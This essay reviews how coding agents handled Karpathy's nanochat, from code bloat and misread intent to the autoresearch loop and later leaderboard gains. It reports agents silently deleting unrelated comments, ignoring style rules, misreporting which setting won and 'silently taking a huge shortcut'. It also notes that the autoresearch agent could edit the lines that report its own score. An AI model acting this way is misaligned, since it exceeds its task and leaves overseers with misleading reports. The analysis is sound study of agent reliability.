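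Agents may also add needless code because they can't see what the author takes for granted. Karpathy knew that his batch size would always divide evenly among his GPUs. An agent that has read only one function doesn't know this, so it sensibly adds a check. Nobody has measured how much extra code this produces. It can't be the only cause, because code also grew bloated in SlopCodeBench, where the agent had written all of it. Even there, though, each new session started without the reasons behind the previous session's choices.

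### Whether the extra code matters

One possible defense of the agents is that Karpathy was judging production code by the standards of a tutorial. A payment service, unlike a training run, should keep running when one request fails. The prompt experiment gives this defense some support. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid defensive code and the other habits, the number of stages in which it passed every test fell from 29 of 196 to 18, so some of the checks may have been useful. The result is noisy, since a single early mistake can make every later stage fail, and GPT-5.3 Codex passed the same number with and without the prompt. The defense also doesn't cover handlers that hide errors, since even in production code such as a shop's software, a price of 0 is worse than an error message.

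Length might also matter less if agents will do the maintenance. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether messy code made an agent's next stage go worse. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.02). The number of lines correlated weakly with the pass rate (−0.21) and more strongly with the next stage's cost (0.50), presumably because the agent has to read more. Later stages have more code and more requirements, so length may not be the cause. Badly arranged code therefore seems to do agents little harm, at least over eight stages or fewer, but long code is probably more expensive for them to work on.

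Neither defence works for nanochat, because it exists for people to read. Karpathy told Patel that the repository was already "a pretty large beast", and every unnecessary line slows down a learner who rebuilds it by hand, as he recommends. An unnecessary exception handler also misleads the learner into thinking that the error can happen at that point and that the program can safely continue. An assertion such as nanochat's check on the batch size takes one line and shows the learner what the author assumed.

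Most research code falls somewhere between a payment service and a tutorial. Nobody will maintain a script that tests one idea and is then thrown away, so three redundant classes in it do little harm. But the hidden comma in the maths evaluation would do as much damage there as anywhere else, because the researcher keeps the result.

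## How agents misread what the author intended

An agent that doesn't know what an author takes for granted may add needless code, but it can do more damage when it edits existing code. Code shows what its author did but seldom why, so the agent has to guess what a line is for before changing it. If nothing in its context explains the line, the agent will most likely assume it serves the purpose that similar lines usually serve in other projects.

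### Reasons that the code leaves out

nanochat's starting weights are a good example. Before training begins, a program fills each of the model's matrices with numbers, normally small random ones. Wang (2026), in notes on the code, lists several departures from the usual recipes. The matrices at the output end of each block (one of the model's repeated stages) start at exactly zero. The table that turns input tokens into vectors starts with a spread of 0.8, far more than a standard recipe would give it, and the layer that makes the final predictions starts with a spread of only 0.001.

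Weights of zero are often a bug. To see why they work here, treat a block as a formula with two weights:

*y* = *x* + *w* · *v* · *x*

With *w* at 0, the block's output equals its input. A small change in *x* changes *y* by the same amount, so the gradient reaches the earlier blocks at full strength. The gradient for *w* is proportional to *v* · *x*, which isn't zero, so *w* starts changing at the first step. Without the "*x* +", the earlier blocks would get no gradient until *w* had changed. If *v* were also 0, neither weight would ever change.

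If an agent replaced the zeros with ordinary random numbers, the model would still train, perhaps slightly worse, and no test would fail. A well-read agent could work out the reason for the zeros, because many people who train language models know the trick. Other reasons exist only in the author's memory, for instance when a run went badly and the author changed a number without writing down why.

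### An overnight attempt to speed up nanochat

On 6 February 2026, a day after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the machine-learning engineer Yuchen Jin posted on X about trying both as AI engineers. He gave each a copy of nanochat and asked it to shorten the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level. The agents read the code, ran small benchmarks, wrote plans and started full training runs while Jin slept. The fullest account is gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take*, a blog post in the voice of an AI character that quotes Jin's thread and Karpathy's reply. A summary in that week's AINews newsletter, *a quiet day* (2026), matches it in outline.

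Opus cut the run from 174.42 to 171.40 minutes. A compiler setting saved 1.3%, a change to an optimizer parameter saved 0.3%, and a cleanup freed a gigabyte of memory. Codex kept the GPUs busier, but the quality of its final model dropped. High utilization means the chips are doing a lot of arithmetic per second, whether or not it helps the model learn. Codex also ran out of context at one point, which may have contributed to the drop. Jin concluded that Opus won and that its million-token context window mattered.

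The starting time matches the 2.91-hour record then on nanochat's leaderboard, so Opus was improving code that Karpathy had already tuned. Still, it saved only three minutes, worth about $1.20 at nanochat's rental price. The savings from nearly 60 runs would pay for one full training run. The next leaderboard entry saved about nine minutes.

Karpathy replied that he had tried to use the models this way and "basically failed". He said they couldn't productively improve nanochat when the goal was left open. He had tried twice to build a closed loop, in which the agent runs experiments and acts on the results without a person, and had ideas for a third attempt. Opus 4.6 had been out for one day, so much of this experience was probably with earlier models. He still called the models "incredibly net useful" for well-defined tasks with a person watching. AINews (2026) reported in March that his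 agents had made nanochat's training measurably faster.

### The precision cast

One of Karpathy's examples was a conversion of numbers from one format to another, which programmers call a cast. nanochat does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers because they are fast and take little memory. Just before calculating the loss, it copies the model's scores into 32 bits:

```python
# simplified
logits = output_layer(x)               # one 16-bit score per possible token
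logits = logits.float()                # the cast
loss = cross_entropy(logits, targets)
```

An agent trying to save memory or time would quickly notice this line. For a batch of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the model produces about a billion scores. These take up 2 GB in 16 bits, and the 32-bit copy takes another 4 GB. Removing the cast saves memory and time, and the script still runs.

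The cast protects the loss calculation, which sums one term for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the term for the correct token is 1 and each of the other 32,767 is 0.0001. The sum is about 4.28, so the correct token's probability is 1/4.28, or 23%, and the loss is 1.45. The usual 16-bit training format, bfloat16, can only represent steps of 1/128 between 1 and 2. If a program started from 1 and added the small terms one at a time in that format, each result would round back to 1, giving a probability of 100% and a loss of 0.

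PyTorch's own functions avoid the worst of this, but rounding can still hide small differences. Two of the validation losses on nanochat's leaderboard, 0.74504 and 0.74645, would round to the same number in bfloat16.

Whether a project needs the cast also depends on code elsewhere. PyTorch's autocast, the feature that switches on low-precision arithmetic, still computes standard loss functions in 32 bits, so a cast just before the loss may be redundant in a project that uses it. nanochat used autocast in October 2025, but its June 2026 README says it now sets precision explicitly. The same cast could therefore have been nearly useless in the earlier version and essential in the later one.

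Karpathy meant that nobody should delete the cast without an experiment showing that lower precision is safe. At the leaderboard's scale, that means at least two runs, one with the cast and one without, for about $140. If the difference were small, the researcher would need more runs to tell it from chance.

### The compiler flags

His other technical example was torch.compile, which translates a model's Python code into faster GPU code. A PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang explains that this happens the first time the program calls the function, and the program waits until it finishes. Typical speedups are 1.5 to 2 times. The compiler also has many optional flags. Karpathy said some can easily add another 1% of speed but may add 30 minutes of compiling.

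| Length of training run | Saved by a 1% speedup | Net effect with 30 minutes of extra compiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 hours (nanochat's speedrun) | 1.7 minutes | 28 minutes slower |
| 24 hours | 14 minutes | 16 minutes slower |
| 50 hours | 30 minutes | No change |
| 200 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours faster |

A laboratory training a model for weeks would want the flag, but someone following nanochat as a tutorial would not. PyTorch can store compiled code and reuse it across runs, but a researcher who keeps changing the model will often have to recompile. Karpathy said he "wouldn't reliably expect the model to notice, consider, or flag this". He also said that the modded-nanoGPT community bans this sort of tuning.

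Benchmarks can easily miss the extra compile time because many leave out the first few steps, when compiling happens, so that start-up doesn't distort the time per step. An agent that optimized such a benchmark would correctly report a 1% gain while making every run half an hour longer. Jin's biggest gain, a little over two minutes, also came from a compiler setting, and neither account of his experiment gives the extra compile time.

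Compiler settings can affect results as well as speed. ezyang (2025) notes that compiling may swap one implementation of matrix multiplication for another or add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the output. The differences are usually harmless, but someone still has to check the model's quality after a change meant only to make it faster.

nanochat has one more requirement that doesn't appear in the timing. By June 2026 its README asked that any change work at every model depth, because the project trains a whole series of models of different sizes. An optimizer setting that gains 0.3% at one depth might lose more at another, and an agent that tests only the GPT-2 run would never find out.

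### Deleted comments, ignored rules and a misread table

Karpathy also reported failures on simpler tasks. Opus silently removed comments that had nothing to do with its task, to which his response was "Rude!". This does more harm than untidiness, because comments are the usual place to record a reason and an agent remembers nothing between sessions. One session can therefore remove the only explanation that would have stopped the next:

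```python
logits = logits.float()   # 32 bits for the loss, don't remove    (at the start)
logits = logits.float()   #                                       (after session 1)
                          # session 2 deletes the "redundant" cast
```

Opus also broke the style rules in Karpathy's CLAUDE.md file, yet it could list every violation when he asked. The rules must have been in its context for it to do that, so missing information doesn't explain this case. A question about violations is only about the rules, but while the model is writing a function, the rules compete with everything else in the context and with habits from training. If that is the explanation, a separate review at the end, like the one the LessWrong commenter suggested, should catch many of the violations.

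The strangest report was that Opus misread its own results. Its table showed that a setting Karpathy called xyz worked best at 20, and it announced that 12 had won. This has nothing to do with the author's intent. A script could pick the best row and remove the opportunity for error:

```python
best = min(results, key=lambda r: r["val_loss"])   # lower loss is better
print(best["xyz"])
```

A wrong value matters a great deal in a closed loop because every later experiment would start from it. Since nanochat's loss and CORE scores can disagree, somebody also has to decide which one to use before a script can pick the best result.

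These complaints come from one user in the first week of February, and Karpathy published no logs with them.

### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that is unsure about a cast could ask the user. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested whether asking helps in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They removed important details from SWE-bench Verified bug reports and had a second model play a user who knew the full report. Agents that interacted with this user performed up to 74% better than agents that worked alone, a relative gain that would raise a 20% success rate to about 35%. However, the models struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones, and they seldom asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to.

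Those were models from 2024, and the reports were clearly missing information. The cast is a harder case because nothing appears to be missing. An agent that assumes the line is a leftover isn't uncertain about it, so it has no reason to ask.

Users disagreed about whether the February models were better at understanding intent. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, the blogger thezvi quotes one user who had given the model about 15 medium-sized tasks without a failure, but once caught it "silently taking a huge shortcut" and wished it would ask questions more readily. Another found it noticeably better at understanding their intent. A third said that in long sessions it lost the details of the original prompt after a few compactions, in which the harness replaces old text with a summary to free up space. A summary that keeps what the agent did but not why would have the same problem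 as code.

The reports on the other model that thezvi collected in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* were just as mixed. One reviewer said that when a prompt left out details, the model made assumptions "shockingly similar" to his own decisions. Another went back to the older GPT-5.2 for work likely to involve ambiguous requests. One user liked that Codex objected to flawed plans, whereas Opus built whatever he asked for. These are first impressions from people with different projects. A model will guess a reviewer's decisions well if they are conventional, but Karpathy's decisions in nanochat often aren't.

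### Developers who knew their projects well

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that measured the time lost to such misunderstandings together with everything else that slows developers down. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects, most of which they had contributed to for years. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. Developers who used AI mostly worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster.

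One likely cause METR identified was that the developers had unwritten knowledge about the projects that the models lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting them. Like Karpathy in October 2025, they were fast at their own code and held it to a high standard.

The result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. In February 2026 METR published early figures from a follow-up. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable, largely because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true speedup is likely to be larger.

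### Instruction files

The obvious remedy is to write the reasons down where the agent will read them, usually in an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested several coding agents on tasks with and without such a file. Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by about 3% on average, while files written by the projects' own developers raised it by about 4%. Both kinds made the agents explore and test more, and raised costs by roughly 20%. The researchers recommend including only the minimum that an agent needs.

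A generated file is mostly a summary of what the agent could find by reading the code, so it's not surprising that it adds cost and little else. The developers' files can contain things that aren't in the code. For nanochat, a useful file might be very short:

```text
- No DDP container. The optimizer averages gradients itself.
- Keep logits.float() before the loss. Removing it needs a full comparison run.
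- Include compile time in any claimed speedup.
```

Each line states a fact that would change a specific decision, much like the short description that helped GPT-5 restore import chains in Li and colleagues' tests.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed instruction files, which seems to contradict Karpathy's experience. The difference may be that an instruction to run the tests with a particular tool applies at one moment and is either followed or not, while a style rule applies to every line of a long session. The tests also couldn't measure style, so the study doesn't show whether an instruction file makes code look more like its author's.

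Someone replying to Karpathy's thread proposed a more formal version, with a file of structured entries explaining why the code is written as it is and a contract listing which settings an experiment may change. The contract could work if software enforced it, for example by rejecting any edit to a protected file. But the explanations would still be text in the context, and Opus had already recited such text and then not followed it.

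### Memory built from a project's history

Projects that use version control already have a record of why their code changed. Each commit, or saved change, comes with a message that often explains it, and a linked discussion may say more. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, let an agent use this record by searching up to 7,000 earlier commits by keyword and opening the ones that looked relevant, and by reading short summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files.

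They tested it only on finding the right files for a bug fix, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An answer counted as correct if the agent's top five guesses included every file that the real fix had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 71.6% to 76.5%, with the commit search contributing more than the summaries. On 130 newer tasks, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 66.2%, a difference of four tasks. The SWE-bench Verified average rose despite a large drop in the smaller projects.

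| Project | Average number of commits | Tasks | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | 43,900 | 34 | 76.5% | 82.4% |
| sympy | 39,800 | 73 | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| astropy | 31,200 | 22 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Django | 29,200 | 231 | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| scikit-learn | 25,100 | 32 | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Sphinx | 17,200 | 44 | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| pytest | 12,400 | 18 | 61.1% | 77.8% |
| Projects with fewer than 10,000 | 4,500 | 46 | 67.4% | 54.3% |

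The table doesn't really support Wang and colleagues' claim of a clear correlation between richer histories and larger gains. Sphinx and pytest gained the most and have much shorter histories than matplotlib and sympy. The last row stands out because the agent, when given the memory, failed six of the 31 tasks it had been getting right. The researchers suggest that short histories contain too little relevant information. If so, the method is least suitable for a project like nanochat, which was under four months old when Jin ran his test.

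Agents can also leave notes for each other. In *STRATUM*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) had Claude Sonnet investigate eight real bugs and write down the causes it found and the attempts that failed. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, then tried to diagnose the same bugs in a fresh session. It named the right file in 21 of 24 trials with the notes and in 6 of 24 without them. It also used about 43,000 input tokens per trial with the notes, compared with about 197,000 without them. Putting the entire project in the context worked equally well (14 of 16 trials), but it took about 164,000 tokens for a single call and was possible only because the two projects were small.

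The notes described the same bug the model had to diagnose, so this is partly a test of whether it can read the answer. A slightly harder version pooled all 26 notes, most of them about other bugs, and the model succeeded on all eight. Neither version shows that notes from one problem help with a different one.

To measure how much of a project's organization is invisible in its code, the same researchers took 852 commits from four Python projects and listed every pair of files that had changed together. In 47% of the pairs, neither a chain of imports nor a matching test name connected the two files. They attribute these joint changes to shared conventions and duplicated logic, which a maintainer knows about but an agent following imports would miss.

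Suppose an agent removes the precision cast, sees a 1% speedup and no crash, and records that the cast is unnecessary. Agents in later sessions would then treat the mistake as an established fact about the project. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), warns that a successful patch can leave behind an overgeneralized lesson. It also notes that most evaluations still score single tasks, so they can't show whether a remembered lesson helped or hurt later.

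### Asking for a plan first

An easier remedy is to have the agent describe its changes before making them. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. One user in thezvi's collection has Claude draft a plan, Codex criticize it and carry it out, and Claude check the result. A similar proposal in the nanochat thread has one agent suggest changes and a second try to break them. But a second model may share the first one's assumptions, in which case both would mistake an intentional cast for a redundant one.

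The author doesn't have that problem. Reading a plan takes a minute or two, and Karpathy would object at once if it included "remove redundant cast". The compiler flag would be harder to catch, since a reader couldn't tell from "tune compiler settings" that it meant an extra half hour. Jin's agents did write plans that night, but he was asleep when they carried them out.

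## Later agents on the same repository

Karpathy told Jin in early February 2026 that he had twice failed to get agents to improve nanochat on their own. By the second week of March, agents working without human involvement had cut the project's record training time by 11%. His general opinion of coding agents had already changed before he spoke to Jin, mostly because of other kinds of work.

### From 20% to 80%

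In his January notes, Karpathy wrote that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, as The Decoder reported. According to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a set of notes on the same post, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand with autocomplete in November and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in roughly two decades of programming. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he said that, with some asterisks, coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and attributed the change to higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity.

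The Decoder's headline that Karpathy called agents useless in October overstates his reversal. He had called them net unhelpful for nanochat, and he told Patel at about the same time that he used them daily, so a 20% share in November is not surprising. The 80% figure measures who typed the code, not how good it was, and he complained about bloat in the same January notes.

Karpathy's example in February was a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the task in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished program, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He said the same project would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. But public code contains many dashboards, and anyone can see whether one works. The example is therefore good evidence that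 agents had become more persistent, but only weak evidence that they could handle code like nanochat's.

### Eight agents and a larger network

Also in February, Karpathy set up eight agents as a research team. He found them "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea" but not at generating ideas, according to Rhodes's blog post *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, which quotes him. The agents ran variations that made little sense. They skipped strong baselines, comparing changes with a weak version of the program instead of the best one available. They also didn't properly ablate their changes (remove parts one at a time to see which matter) or control for how much computing each run used.

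That last fault produced the finding Karpathy singled out. An agent "discovered" that a larger hidden size, the width of the network, lowers validation loss. The result was true but worthless. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, and with it the arithmetic for every token. In this invented example, the agent has made the first two runs and not the third:

| Run | Width | Training time | Validation loss |
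|---|---|---|---|
| Existing network | 768 | 1 hour | 0.80 |
| Wider network | 1,536 | 4 hours | 0.76 |
| Existing network, trained for as long | 768 | 4 hours | 0.75 |

The wider network beats the existing one only because it used four times as much computing. The existing network would have reached a lower loss than the wider one if it had also trained for four hours. With a small dataset, the first two rows might still have been interesting, because a larger network can memorize its training text and then do worse on held-out text. Karpathy had to explain to the agent that language models train in what he called the infinite data regime, where a model is rarely trained on the same passage twice. Memorizing doesn't help there, and a bigger network trained for longer will get a lower loss.

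nanochat's design should have made the mistake less likely. A user sets one number, the depth, and the code calculates the width, the learning rates and the length of training from it so that the model makes the best use of the computing it gets. An agent that changes only the width departs from a balance that Karpathy had already worked out.

### Autoresearch as an algorithm

In March Karpathy published a much smaller project in which that mistake is hard to make. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes it as giving an agent "a small but real LLM training setup" and letting it experiment overnight. Three files matter. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines, according to Fortune (2026). A second file prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent has to leave it alone. The third, `program.md`,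 holds the instructions, and only the person edits that one. The procedure amounts to this:

```python
best = run(train_py)               # five minutes of training, then one score
while True:
    edit = agent.propose()         # after reading the code and earlier results
    score = run(train_py + edit)
    if score < best:               # lower is better
        best = score               # keep the edit
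    else:
        undo(edit)
```

Each run gets exactly five minutes of training, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. A network twice as wide would process roughly a quarter as many tokens in that time, so its score already accounts for the extra computation.

The score is validation loss in bits per byte, which nanochat's leaderboard also uses. It is the model's total prediction error on the held-out text divided by the length of that text in bytes. If one tokenizer's tokens average 4 bytes and another's average 5, a model with a loss of 2.8 bits per token on the first and a model with 3.5 on the second both score 0.70. Comparing them by loss per token would wrongly rank the first model higher.

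Karpathy also removed much of what had caused trouble in October. The program trains on one GPU, so it doesn't need to average gradients or use the DDP container. An agent can read all of `train.py` at once, whereas nanochat's code is spread over dozens of files. The agent also no longer had to guess his intentions, because he had reduced them to one number.

### What the agents found

The plot Karpathy posted at the launch, which Garry's List reproduces, shows 83 runs and 15 kept changes. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a later session that lasted ten and a half hours and lowered the loss by about 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The largest single gain came from halving the batch size.

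Karpathy also ran agents on nanochat itself, using a 12-layer model. Bansal (2026), in *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, reported 110 code changes in 12 hours, which improved the loss without slowing training. After about two days, the agents had tried roughly 700 changes, and Karpathy kept about 20 improvements. The gains from all 20 added up and carried over to the 24-layer model on the leaderboard, cutting the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. In gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy calls this a first in about twenty years of having ideas, implementing them, checking the loss and planning the next step by hand.

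The changes from these runs fall into three groups.

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Settings | batch size, depth, learning rates and their schedules, how far back each layer can look |
| Gaps in the existing code | a missing multiplier in the attention layers, no regularization on one set of weights |
| New components | the smear gate, the backout connection |

Most of the 15 items on the list are settings. The two gaps, a missing multiplier on attention scores and missing regularization, appear in The Bitcoin Street Journal's short notice *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). An attention layer compares the current token with earlier ones and turns the scores into shares of its attention. If two earlier tokens score 1 and 0, they get 73% and 27%. With a multiplier of 3, they get 95% and 5%. Without a multiplier, the layer may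 spread its attention too thinly. Regularization shrinks weights slightly at each training step to keep them from growing without good reason. Both omissions are easy to overlook because the program still works.

The new components came from a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Karpathy had changed the instructions so that the agent would look at modded-nanoGPT for inspiration. In a thread on Hacker News, he wrote that the agent came back with a lot of tuning but also with new PyTorch code, some of which helped:

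```python
# simplified
x = x + gate(x) * previous_token(x)    # smear: mix in the token before
...
x = x - amount * x_from_middle_layer   # backout: subtract an earlier result
```

Karpathy wrote this in reply to people who thought the agent was only tuning settings, which automatic methods have done for years. Bayesian optimization, for instance, fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next settings to try. One commenter argued that it would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. Karpathy called the comparison "wrong and short-sighted", arguing that the agent learns as it goes and can rewrite any of the code. But he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning", and said he had considered the name "autotune".

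The second round fits what Karpathy had found in February. People had invented the smear gate and the backout connection, and he told the agent where to look. The agent chose from the ideas it found there, got them working in a different codebase and discarded those that didn't help. This is useful work, and it was one of the things he had said in October that agents couldn't do.

### The leaderboard since February

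The largest saving of these weeks came from a change that the loop couldn't have made.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Larger batch of data per step | 2.76 | 9 minutes |
| 4 March | Training text switched to NVIDIA's ClimbMix | 2.02 | 44 minutes |
| By 11 March | Autoresearch, round 1 | 1.80 | 13 minutes |
| 14 March | Autoresearch, round 2 | 1.65 | 9 minutes |

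The *nanochat* leaderboard credits the dataset change to ddudek, a contributor, and Karpathy. The change saved twice as much time as both autoresearch rounds combined. That doesn't show that people are twice as good at research as agents, because the dataset change came first, when there was more time left to save, and nobody has said whether ddudek or Karpathy used an agent for it. The autoresearch project puts data preparation in the file that the agent must not edit. This is sensible because if a new dataset also supplied the held-out text, an agent could lower its loss just by choosing text that is easier to predict. The leaderboard avoids this problem by using CORE, a set of 22 tests that doesn't change with the training data.

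The last entry scored 0.2626 on CORE, according to Apidog, compared with 0.2571 after the dataset change. The hours may therefore slightly understate the progress, though CORE scores are noisy.

According to RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automatically generated summary, 1.65 hours was still the record on 21 June. METR (2026) and Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) document that agents kept setting records on the related NanoGPT speedrun. The newest nanochat commit that RepoPilot lists is by Karpathy and is titled "tried and failed at DyT". DyT is a proposed replacement for a model's normalization layers.

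### When a score can replace understanding

An agent in this loop never has to know why a line is there. It can delete the line, train for five minutes and put it back if the loss gets worse. Some of the mistakes Karpathy complained about earlier would have come out differently under such a rule, supposing that each were tried on nanochat with a fixed training time:

| Edit | Effect on the score | Result |
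|---|---|---|
| Add the DDP container | Slower steps, so less training in the time allowed | Undone, if the slowdown is larger than the noise |
| Remove the precision cast | Faster steps, but a higher loss if the precision mattered | Undone, if the damage shows in time |
| Catch exceptions just in case | None | Undone, unless the same edit also contains a real gain |
| Add a compiler flag that costs two extra minutes of compiling | Faster steps, and compiling doesn't count | Kept |

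The agents that insisted on the container in October would have dropped it without learning about nanochat's optimizer. The compiler flag is not caught because the five minutes exclude start-up and compilation.

A more general weakness is that gains can come from chance. A training run starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. A Hacker News commenter noticed that the last improvement kept in the launch plot was a change of seed from 42 to 137. There is no reason for one seed to be better than another, so that gain was luck.

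It is possible to estimate how many lucky gains to expect. Suppose that no edit had any effect and the scores differed only by chance. The second run would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best of three a third of the time, and run number *k* would set a new record with probability 1/*k*. Over 83 runs the loop would keep

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83 ≈ 4

changes, all of them worthless. It actually kept 15, so most were probably real. But a few may not have been, and each lucky record also makes it harder for a small real gain to beat the best score. Karpathy later wrote that a gain from warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, "did NOT reproduce", and neither did seed 137. "These things are fragile", he added, in a post that a participant in a discussion on GitHub quotes.

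Repeating runs solves this but takes more compute. If chance moves the loss by 0.002 from run to run (an invented figure) and an edit improves it by 0.001, it takes about 32 runs with the edit and 32 without to get the uncertainty down to half the gain. At five minutes each, the 64 runs take a little over five hours on one GPU. At nanochat's full 1.65 hours each on eight GPUs, they would cost about $2,500. In the conference talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) describes a similar loop in which a record has to pass a statistical threshold before it counts.

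Short runs can also mislead, because what helps for five minutes may hurt over an hour. On Hacker News, one user asked what would happen if the agent chose a setting that learns faster at first and then gets stuck. Another, gwern, agreed that the search is greedy and suggested extrapolating the learning curves and occasionally giving discarded candidates a longer run. Results for batch size support this concern. Halving it gave the largest gain in the long autoresearch session, since a smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes. A month earlier, raising it had saved nine minutes on nanochat's leaderboard. The two setups differ in other ways, including the number of GPUs, but the best batch size clearly doesn't carry over from one to the other.

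Hardware also affects scores, because a faster chip does more training in five minutes. Another Hacker News commenter, discussing a version of autoresearch that ran on 16 GPUs of two kinds, said the agent noticed without being told that runs scored better on the newer H200 chips. It then screened ideas on the older chips and confirmed the winners on the H200s. Sceptics replied that the configuration file named both chips and that this strategy is common in published research. Even so, the agent recognised that more computing could be mistaken for a better idea, the same kind of confusion that had fooled the February agent.

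A long search can also overfit the held-out text used for scoring. Each decision to keep a change depends partly on quirks of that text, so after hundreds of comparisons the best program may do better on it than on other text. A participant in the GitHub discussion asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. A Hacker News user wondered whether the gains were "industrialized overfitting" to one model, dataset and machine, and another replied that machine-learning researchers do this anyway.

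The 24-layer result is the best answer to both, because it used twice the depth, a much longer run and a different test. However, it tested the 20 changes together, and some of them may do nothing. Removing them one at a time, with one run per change, would take 20 runs of 1.8 hours and cost about $860.

The score also has to be trustworthy. In notes on the autoresearch code, Low observes that `train.py` takes its time limit from the protected file but calls the evaluation and prints the result itself. The agent can therefore edit the lines that report its score. Low was surprised to find no sophisticated harness around it.

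Some goals have no metric. The submission rules in nanochat's *Leaderboard* weigh a gain in speed against gnarly or esoteric code, and Mintlify's version of the documentation adds that a change must not bloat the codebase. Someone still has to read the code to judge these things. The smear gate and backout connection needed such a reader, because other contributors later added proper starting values for both, according to RepoPilot's list of commits. The commit titles don't show whether the agent or Karpathy had left these out, but training time had improved without them.

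Karpathy's test, according to gu-log, is whether the score takes fairly little compute or can be approximated with less, such as by training a smaller network. Fortune reports that he expects all the leading laboratories to work this way but admits that their training code is far larger than 630 lines.

### Why the results changed

Better models are the obvious explanation for the change Karpathy noticed in December. He saw it across his work within a few weeks, too quickly for his own habits to have caused it.

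Better models explain much less of the change between February and March. In early February he was already using agents he considered transformed, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had just come out, but he still reported failure on open-ended improvement. His eight agents then chose bad experiments. Autoresearch worked a few weeks later, and the biggest change was to the task. The agent now had one short file, a fixed budget and an automatic test of every idea, so a poor experiment took only five minutes and did no lasting harm. The process discarded about 680 of 700 changes, so it could succeed even if the agent's judgement was bad most of the time.

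Karpathy had also become more practised, and because he designed the new setup himself, the effect of his practice is hard to separate from that of the design. In the second round, a one-sentence instruction about modded-nanoGPT produced kinds of change that the default instructions seldom had. One commenter in the launch thread, who had tried a "chief scientist" agent that planned experiments for others to run, called the shortage of novel research "half capability issue and half skill issue".

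The remaining possibility is that the agents were already familiar with nanochat. The code has been public since October 2025, and a model trained on it would be more familiar with its unusual optimizer than the first agents were. Whether the agents of early 2026 were trained on it depends on when their training text ends and what the laboratories put in it. Familiarity might help a model read the code, but the model would still have to find out which of 700 changes would lower the loss, and no public copy contained the combination that reached 1.65 hours. Testing the agents on a renamed copy of the repository, like those Chen and colleagues made of Django, would be one way to find out how much they relied on having seen it.

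None of this directly answers Karpathy's original complaint, because in October he wanted help writing a program to his own design, while in March he wanted a lower number from an existing program. At the Sequoia conference in April, after both autoresearch rounds, he still left design and judgement to the person. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he describes working with agents as going faster while "preserving the quality bar" of professional software, for which the programmer remains responsible.

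## Agents on other research engineering tasks

Autoresearch gave an agent one short file and one number to lower, while Karpathy kept control of nanochat's design. Other results from 2026 mostly show the same division of labour. Agents can usually write and debug the code an experiment needs, and on some tasks they improve a fixed score much faster than skilled people do. They are far weaker at deciding which experiments to run and at recognising that an approach has failed. Few studies test whether agents' code fits an existing project, which is what went wrong at nanochat. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which publish summaries of their internal data but not the data itself.

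### Writing the code for an experiment

*SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) tests the first step of research engineering, turning a described idea into code. It has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. In each task, a model receives the paper's description of an algorithm, the name and arguments of one function, and the files in the project's repository that the function depends on. The model writes the function, and a program checks the function's output on ten test cases.

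To limit memorised answers, the researchers chose papers from 2024. This was a sensible precaution in April 2025, but it is less effective for newer models. The papers had to have public code, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen all 36 repositories, and an agent with web access could look the answers up. A high score from a current model would therefore be weak evidence that it can implement something new. The tasks also don't require the model to find the relevant files, a difficulty that mattered at nanochat.

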